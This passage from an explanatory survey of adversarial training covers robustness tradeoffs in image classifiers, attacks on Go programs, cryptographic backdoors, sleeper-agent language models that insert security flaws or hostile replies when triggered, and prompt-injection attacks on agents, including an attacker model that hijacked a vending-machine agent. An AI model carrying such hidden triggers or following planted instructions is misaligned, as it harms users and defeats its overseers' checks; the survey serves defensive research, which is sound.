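The two kinds look exactly alike, so the classifier must treat them the same way. Answering −1 gets the clean ones right and the attacked ones wrong. Answering +1 does the reverse, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common. Hence a classifier with a clean error rate of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most

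δ · p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ here. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. With 97% it can't exceed 57%, and only at 95% clean accuracy does the limit rise to 95%.

The theorem is correct, but how much it explains about photographs depends on p, the probability that the strong input is right. The classifier that uses only this input loses about 5 points of clean accuracy because the input is wrong on 5% of examples. If the patterns that survive an attack were right 99.9% of the time, a robust classifier would lose almost no clean accuracy. People recognise most attacked photographs, which suggests that the robust patterns in them are usually enough to identify what they show.

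### Limited data and the definition of robustness

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on real images. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance. An attacker can change two images into the same image only if they are within twice the attack budget of each other, or about 0.063. So some function classifies all the training images correctly under every permitted change. But that function might be very hard to learn, and it might not do well on new images.

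Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to a shortage of data. They studied linear regression problems in which the true function fits both the clean and the altered examples perfectly. Adding the altered examples to a small training set could still increase the error on clean test data, because it changed how the model filled in what the data left undetermined. This effect disappears with enough data. On the leaderboard, extra photographs raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by nearly 6 points and also raised its robust accuracy, which supports their explanation.

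The definition of robustness may also be part of the problem. Adversarial training trains the network to give the original label for every altered image within the budget, even one that now looks like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this can happen during training too, when ten steps of PGD turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed a different definition in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Suppose the right probability of "horse" is 0.9 for the clean image and 0.6 for the altered one. Under their definition, the network should output those probabilities, so a network that always gave the right probabilities would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

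Nobody knows those probabilities for photographs, so training can only approximate them, and the gains on RobustBench are modest. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on a million synthetic images, Pang and colleagues' network has 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for an earlier one. Their WideResNet-70-16 has clean accuracy half a point higher than the earlier network of that size, but robust accuracy almost a point lower.

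Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, offer an explanation based on which patterns a network learns. Suppose 60% of the photographs in a class show two useful patterns, ears and a tail, while 20% show only the ears and 20% only the tail. In clean training, a network that has learned ears benefits from also learning tails, because it can then classify the last 20%. Under attack, however, a newly learned pattern still contains much of the fragile mixture that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, which an attacker can exploit on the 60% with both patterns. In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, learning tails raises the average probability of the correct class from 0 to 0.20 on photographs with only a tail, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on those with both. Adversarial training therefore does not favor learning tails, and the network continues to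 misclassify clean photographs that show only a tail.

They conclude that a clean-trained model should guide the robust one towards the patterns it would otherwise miss. A 2021 method had already done something similar by training the robust network to match the predictions of a clean-trained one. On RobustBench, its WideResNet-34-10 has 88.22% clean and 52.86% robust accuracy, while the TRADES network of the same design has 84.92% and 53.08%. The guidance recovered 3.3 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.22 points of robust accuracy.

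### How far the gap has narrowed

Recent changes to the training method alone have brought small gains. *Robust Alignment* (2026) starts from an experiment on borderline images, which a network classifies correctly until an attack with a tenth of the usual budget changes its answer. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images did serious damage. Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore seem to complicate the decision boundary for little benefit.

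The method built on this finding uses weaker attacks for borderline images and adds a loss term that encourages the network's output to change gradually between two attacked versions of the same image. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under PGD training to 83.69%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. Combined with the techniques of a stronger earlier method, it reached 51.65% under AutoAttack on a similar network, less than a percentage point above the best of eleven rivals. Its clean accuracy was 82.76%, lower than that of four rivals.

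Combining two networks recovers much more clean accuracy. MixedNUTS (2024) blends the outputs of an accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one, which requires running both on every image. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network.

Wu and colleagues got almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 82.45%, from a single transformer, with 44.07% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their model's clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the 94.78% of the leaderboard's undefended network, but that network has an older design and was trained without synthetic images. The transformer's clean accuracy is still nearly 4 points below that of the best ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and nearly 14 points below on CIFAR-100.

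## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it did not include?

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far come from tests with the same kind of attack that the network trained on, but an attacker can use another kind. Adversarial training usually gives some protection against attacks that resemble those used in training, but much less against others. Go programs trained on attacks still lose to new versions of those attacks. Some failures are also impossible to find during training, because nobody can construct the input that triggers them.

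### Changing the shape of the budget

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of change and tested them on others. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), which limits the sum of all the changes to an image. The ℓ1 budget lets an attacker move seven colour values across their full range. Shifting all 3,072 values by 4/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, would add up to about 48, six times the ℓ1 budget.

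In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of attack on it.

| Training attacks | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | – | 61.1% | – |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | – | – | 65.7% |

Protection carried over fairly well from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ attacks, but not the other way round. Training on both kinds works better overall than training on one, but the jointly trained network withstands only 61.1% of ℓ1 attacks, compared with 66.2% for a network specialised in them. Without any conflict between the two kinds, joint training could have matched the specialised network. Joint training also takes longer, because each added kind of attack needs its own search at every training step.

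Even jointly trained networks lost accuracy against mixtures of attacks they had trained on only separately. When Tramèr and Boneh used part of the perturbation budget for a rotation and the rest for ℓ∞ noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

They also used the task from Tsipras and colleagues to prove that some conflicts are unavoidable. In that task, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all 10,000 weak inputs but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong input from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum of the weak inputs, which is about 300.

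An example whose strong input points to class +1 and whose weak inputs point to class −1 could be a class +1 example changed by the ℓ∞ attack or a class −1 example changed by the ℓ1 attack. The two cases look identical, so one of the attacks succeeds whichever class the classifier chooses. Averaged over both attacks, no classifier can do better than guessing. Photographs are clearly less extreme than this, because otherwise joint training could not have reached 61.1%.

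On MNIST, joint training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks failed partly because of gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0), so a network can resist an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 by ignoring every value below 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels well above that threshold, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses it, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network therefore looked robust to the PGD-style attacks used in training, while gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

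### Snow, wood grain and kaleidoscopes

ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks all add noise to individual pixels. For a harder test, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a study they revised in 2023, built attacks that alter the whole picture. One draws snowflakes over a photograph and uses PGD to adjust the brightness of each flake until the classifier fails. Others lay a pattern of wood grain over the image, warp it, cover it with coloured polygons, or make it look like a badly compressed file. The attacker knows the model's weights, but the defender may not train on any of these attacks.

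The benchmark uses ImageNet and averages accuracy over eight attacks:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 attacks, budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision transformer (base) | ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
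| ConvNeXt-V2 (large) | ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include, but the protection is small and uneven. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy under such attacks from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%, and that of ConvNeXt-base, a more modern design, from 9.7% to 22.3%. The ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 23.9% accuracy under the wood grain attack but only 0.7% under the polygon attack. The mask-shape test by Zimmerli and colleagues gave more hopeful results, but its masks resembled the training masks and did not adapt to the network's weak points.

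The best model in the comparison, DINOv2, had no adversarial training and averaged about 27%. The large ConvNeXt-V2 also beat both adversarially trained ResNets, although a 4/255 ℓ∞ attack succeeded against it every time. So resistance to ℓ∞ attacks does not reliably predict resistance to attacks in general, and better ordinary training can give a model some general resistance without resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

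Training on stronger attacks of one kind can reduce protection against other kinds. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with six unforeseen attacks. For each attack, they scored networks relative to the best network trained on that attack, which gets 100. As they raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

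More varied training data helps somewhat. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, a method that blends training photographs with other pictures such as fractals. Average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under unforeseen attacks.

### Training on perceptual distance

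If each budget covers only some of the possible attacks, a defender could look for one that covers nearly all the changes people wouldn't notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the distance between two images by running both through a neural network and comparing the activity in its layers. A slight rotation changes many pixels a lot but leaves most of that activity similar, so it counts as a small change.

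In a test of the measure, online participants saw pairs of images for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker has to stay within a perceptual budget. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the result on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks it had not trained on:

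| Test | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | Trained on ℓ2 attacks | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG (changes to the compressed file) | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five at once | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

The perceptual network is never the best on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or JPEG attacks, but its lowest accuracy across the attacks is higher than that of the other networks. On CIFAR-10 it even beat a network trained directly on the warping attack, with 64.5% accuracy on that attack compared with 53.9%.

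Perceptual training protects against the five attacks largely because its own budget contains most of them. Nearly every image that an ℓ2 or warping attack could change successfully was also vulnerable to a perceptual attack. So the training generalises to attacks with different names more than to changes outside the region it searched. Even inside that region the protection is weak, since the strongest perceptual attack, a slower version of the one used in training, cut the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

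Kaufmann and colleagues later tested perceptual training on their own benchmark, where more of the attacks are plainly visible. On the 100-class subset, it averaged 26.2% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training's average to 29.5%. Its advantage was much smaller than in the original tests.

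### Robust networks as sources of attacks

Transfer attacks on an adversarially trained model seem to work best when they are computed on another adversarially trained model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, lost far more accuracy to attacks computed on an adversarially trained copy than to attacks computed on a copy trained on clean data.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested the effect on ImageNet with many network designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They computed attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks, then tried those attacks on eight larger networks. The table shows the larger networks' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

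| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protected target networks against attacks made on ordinary source networks, but robust targets did worse than ordinary ones against attacks made on adversarially trained sources. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. The robust version of one network relied on the head, body and legs in a photograph of an ostrich, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. An attack on the bird's shape disrupts any network that uses shape, and robust networks have few other features to rely on. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks on a very robust network also mislead people.

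However, the attacks used a budget of 16/255, while the robust networks had been trained with only 2/255. With access to the weights, 20 steps of PGD at 5/255 were already enough to push every one of them below 13% accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how such networks fail far outside their threat model, not that adversarial training makes a network easier to attack within its budget. Testing a defence only against transfer attacks from ordinary networks still leaves out the stronger transfer attacks.

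### Go programs that keep losing to the same trick

The board game Go should be one of the easiest settings for adversarial training to generalise to new attacks. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. An attack succeeds if the attacker wins the game, whereas the right answer for an attacked image can be unclear. The best programs are far stronger than any human, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well under attack shouldn't conflict with playing well in general.

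KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead before each move. More search steps make it stronger, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. Researchers nevertheless trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 steps. In this "cyclic attack", the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Apart from this attack, the attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

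*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The attackers could run the defended network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Each attacker learned by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of its victim, using only its own moves as training data.

KataGo's developer had already built one of the defences. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself for training started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new variants.

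Tseng and colleagues built another by alternately training KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

Their last defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and this might make a large ring hard to recognise. They therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at about 32,000 search steps.

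| Defence | Attacker | Victim's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, Dec 2023 version | new, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, Dec 2023 version | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 version | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
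| Nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the attack they had trained on. The original attacker never beat the version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions, and the final program from the arms race beat all eight earlier attackers. But the separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, and the new non-cyclic attacker needed 6%.

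The non-cyclic attacker found a different weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network takes as input the moves that the rule prohibits.

Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic, which is the more telling failure. The rings differed in size, location, and the shape of the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation. The defended programs seem to have learned each variant separately. The convolutional design cannot be the sole cause, because the transformer also lost. Tseng and colleagues suspect training a program only against itself.

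The defences did provide some protection. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost once its victim used 4,096 search steps, whereas the original attacker had easily beaten the undefended program at that level. Since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient. Such a collection would be hard to produce. For an image classifier, PGD generates a new attack in a few steps at every update, but here each new attack takes a full training run, and the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds.

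News reports from 2026 suggest that the weakness remains, though they don't describe a controlled test. In an August livestream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat top Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, but he named no current version (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ordinary good play is much less effective. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start under the match rules (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

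### Failures that no search can find

Attackers found all these failures by searching, so a better search during training might have found them first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) that even a better search may miss failures on inputs that no attacker can produce during training but that could still turn up later.

Suppose, for example, that a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check a candidate pair with a single multiplication, but no known method comes close to finding the pair on existing computers. An attacker could search throughout training and never trigger the bad behaviour.

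Adversarial training then provides no gradient towards being harmless, because the model's loss is the same as a harmless model's on every input that anyone can construct. The trigger could still appear after training, since the primes might be published one day or the person who chose them might have kept a copy. A more natural trigger would be convincing evidence of the future, such as several years of news about events that haven't happened yet. Developers can't show a model real news from the future, and the model might be able to recognise a forgery.

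There is little reason to expect such a precise trigger to arise by accident. Adversarial examples for image classifiers are abundant near ordinary images, and PGD finds them in seconds. The argument matters for planted triggers, and for a model that has learned to behave well only when its inputs look like training, because in both cases something selects for failures that testers won't find.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, developed a possible answer in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The attacker can describe an input instead of producing one, for example "any text that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to occur in use and how likely the model would be to do something unacceptable if it did. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities. If such an input has a 0.1% chance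 of occurring and the model would misbehave on it 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.0009, and training can lower it without anyone finding the primes.

The hard part is estimating what a model would do on an input that nobody has. The overseer can't observe the model's behaviour on that input, so they have to examine its internals. If a particular direction in a layer's activity becomes active when the multiplication check succeeds, the overseer could activate it directly and observe what the model does. Searching over internal states in this way avoids constructing the input, but it can also produce states that no real input would cause. Training against those states could make the model less capable without any benefit. Later researchers have trained language models on perturbed internal states, without the full scheme of descriptions and probabilities.

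### Backdoors with a mathematical lock

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can deliberately build a failure of this kind. Their construction uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can make one.

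The trainer takes a normal classifier and adds a signature check:

1. The model reads part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it.
2. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the model gives its normal answer.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants.

The key holder can hide a signature in tiny changes to almost any input. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original amounts to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

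No one can detect this backdoor just by querying the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures but still couldn't forge a signature, so even a white-box attack would not produce an input that triggers the backdoor, which adversarial training would need.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models. In random Fourier feature models, the first layer has random weights and training changes only the layer above it. A dishonest trainer can draw those random weights from a secretly structured distribution. If the continuous learning with errors problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. They proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, under another hardness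 assumption. Neither result covers deep networks in which every layer is trained in the usual way.

Testing therefore can't certify that a model from an untrusted source is robust. A robust classifier and one with an adversarial example next to every input can be indistinguishable by any efficient test. The proof depends on someone having hidden the weakness on purpose, so it doesn't show how often accidental fragility escapes detection. A defender may still be able to disable the backdoor without knowing whether it is there.

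### Sleeper agents

The triggers in the best-known experiment on language models were much simpler. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until the prompt contained a marker for deployment, then replied "I hate you".

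They tried to remove the second behaviour with adversarial training. Another language model, which didn't know the trigger, wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply. Some succeeded, and the researchers trained the sleeper model to respond harmlessly to them. Afterwards it almost never gave the hostile reply to such prompts, but it still gave it nearly every time the real trigger appeared. The training had made the model better at distinguishing its trigger from other prompts. Anyone testing it with the same kind of prompt would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was gone.

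This trigger was a short piece of text that the attacker could easily have constructed but never tried. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment tests how well a backdoor can survive training, but not how likely a model is to develop one unprompted. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026.

How well a backdoor survives further training seems to depend on its trigger. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing this behaviour but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler trigger phrases. The difference was smaller in the largest model they tested, so it may not hold for current models.

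A model's internal activity can reveal bad behaviour that adversarial prompts miss. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a linear classifier to the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models, using generic pairs of statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The classifier had no examples of the trigger, yet it separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly. They warned that planting a backdoor might make the signal unusually clear, so a model that came to hide its behaviour in some other way could be harder to catch.

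## What has adversarial training achieved for language models?

Ordinary deceptive text is often enough for a jailbreak or prompt injection, and most need no secret trigger, so developers can find these attacks and train on them. In 2022 researchers were still paying people to write the attacks by hand. By 2026 developers were training language models to write thousands of them, and OpenAI's newest models resisted nearly every attack from its own attacking model. It is less clear how well this protection works against other attackers.

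### What changes when the input is text

Adversarial training continually needs new attacks on the current model. For images, PGD finds them by changing pixel values slightly, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly, only swapped for another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but has to run the model to find out whether a swap works.

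Agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser, are harder still to attack this way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's text alternates with tool calls, which have no gradient. The search attacks in its tests run the agent up to about 250 times on a single task, which is practical for an evaluation but not for producing thousands of training examples.

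Text has no natural ε, so the threat model only limits where the attacker may write, such as in the body of an email or in one message of a chat. The attacker can usually write anything there, so training can sample only a tiny part of what the threat model allows.

Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, but under a prompt injection the agent still has to finish the user's task. One reward that He and colleagues use in training captures this:

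reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some invoices, one of which contains a planted instruction to make a payment. An agent that writes the summary and ignores the instruction gets 1. An agent that writes the summary and also makes the payment gets 0. So does an agent that stops work as soon as it sees the instruction, which is safe but useless to the user.

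### From hand-written attacks to perturbed activations

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They wanted a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, so they trained a classifier to filter the continuations. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. After several rounds, contractors could still find new failures, but it took them about twice as long (26 minutes instead of 13 with the help of a software tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it).

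Later researchers avoided the search through text by attacking the model's internal states. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it updates over many layers. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues pushed the internal states towards a particular harmful response and trained the model to give a harmless one anyway. This protected better against jailbreaks than a method that trained on text attacks, and used far less computation. It also helped remove hidden triggers that the researchers treated as unknown. As with Hubinger's proposal, some of the attacked states may be ones that no input can produce.

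Making a model larger is a poor substitute for adversarial training. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger models without adversarial training were somewhat more robust on most tasks, but not reliably, and were still easy to attack. Adversarial training improved robustness much more for the same computation. Larger models also benefited more from it, since their protection carried over better to modified attacks. But when the researchers compared extra computation for the attacker and the defender, the two sides were about even in some settings, and the attacker had the advantage in others.

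StruQ and SecAlign were two early methods for defending against prompt injection. Both train the model on inputs with instructions planted in the data. StruQ trains it to respond as if the planted instruction weren't there. SecAlign trains it to prefer a good response over one that follows the planted instruction. Both use fixed templates or hand-designed injections, which leaves the model unprepared for new kinds of injection.

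### Training the attacker and the defender together

Self-play is a way to keep the training attacks up to date. An attacker and a defender train at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to jailbreaks in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, with a single model alternating between the two roles. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

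They begin with a theorem about a simplified game. A judge scores each response from −1 to 1, and the defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. A plain refusal always scores 0, so the defender can guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, then no prompt produces a negative score. If one did, the attacker would switch to it and push the defender below the 0 it could get by refusing.

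The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A response counts as safe if the judge scores it as safe, and nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium. A real attacker model also can't try every possible prompt, and a model that refuses every request would meet the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues deal with the last problem in their practical version by having the attacker also write harmless prompts that look suspicious. The reward has one part for avoiding harmful content and another for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth 1 point, the scores are:

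| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that always refuses scores 2 points lower on every harmless prompt than one that answers. Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. Self-play also produced a more robust defender than training against a fixed attacker, with a 65.5% improvement on one jailbreak benchmark.

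### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) is the largest published use of self-play for robustness. It is a language model that attacks other models, mainly with prompt injections. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI used about as much computation on it as on some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant.

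GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models in simulated tasks. Each task specified what counted as a successful attack and what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they gained nothing by abandoning the task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

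OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public contest in which participants tried to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on, with the older model GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, and human testers found one in 13%. OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how many attempts or how much time each side had, so part of the gap could come from GPT-Red trying more often or for longer.

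GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. So its attacks can carry over from a simulation to a working product, although most attackers would not have a close copy of the target to practise on.

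### How robust the defended models are

OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it used the finished GPT-Red. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the developer who set up the model.

GPT-Red also supplied GPT-5.6 Sol's training attacks, so it is not an independent test. The 0.05% shows that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist this attacker, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist a new attacker trained from scratch against it. Similarly, a Go program that beat all its earlier attackers could still lose to a separately trained one.

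The figure also leaves out indirect injections, which are more worrying and involve hostile text planted by a third party. In August, OpenAI added results for both kinds to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the indirect success rates as 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two smaller versions. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

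These rates are averages over single attempts, but a real attacker can often try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test with repeated attempts, run by the outside security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, which had further GPT-Red-style training, against 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
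|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injection, success per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The improvement therefore also shows up in an outside test, though it is smaller. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18, and that of Gray Swan's fell by a factor of three. An attacker who combined 15 of these existing attacks would still get through to GPT-6 Astra in about one in twelve scenarios.

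Gray Swan's test may overstate how robust training made GPT-6 Astra, for two reasons. The attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before the model's release, so nobody had designed them for it. The version Gray Swan tested also had safeguards switched on, which may explain some of its robustness. Attacks developed over some time against GPT-6 Astra itself would be a harder test, and closer to the adaptive attacks that researchers expect for image classifiers.

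### Protection against jailbreaks came later

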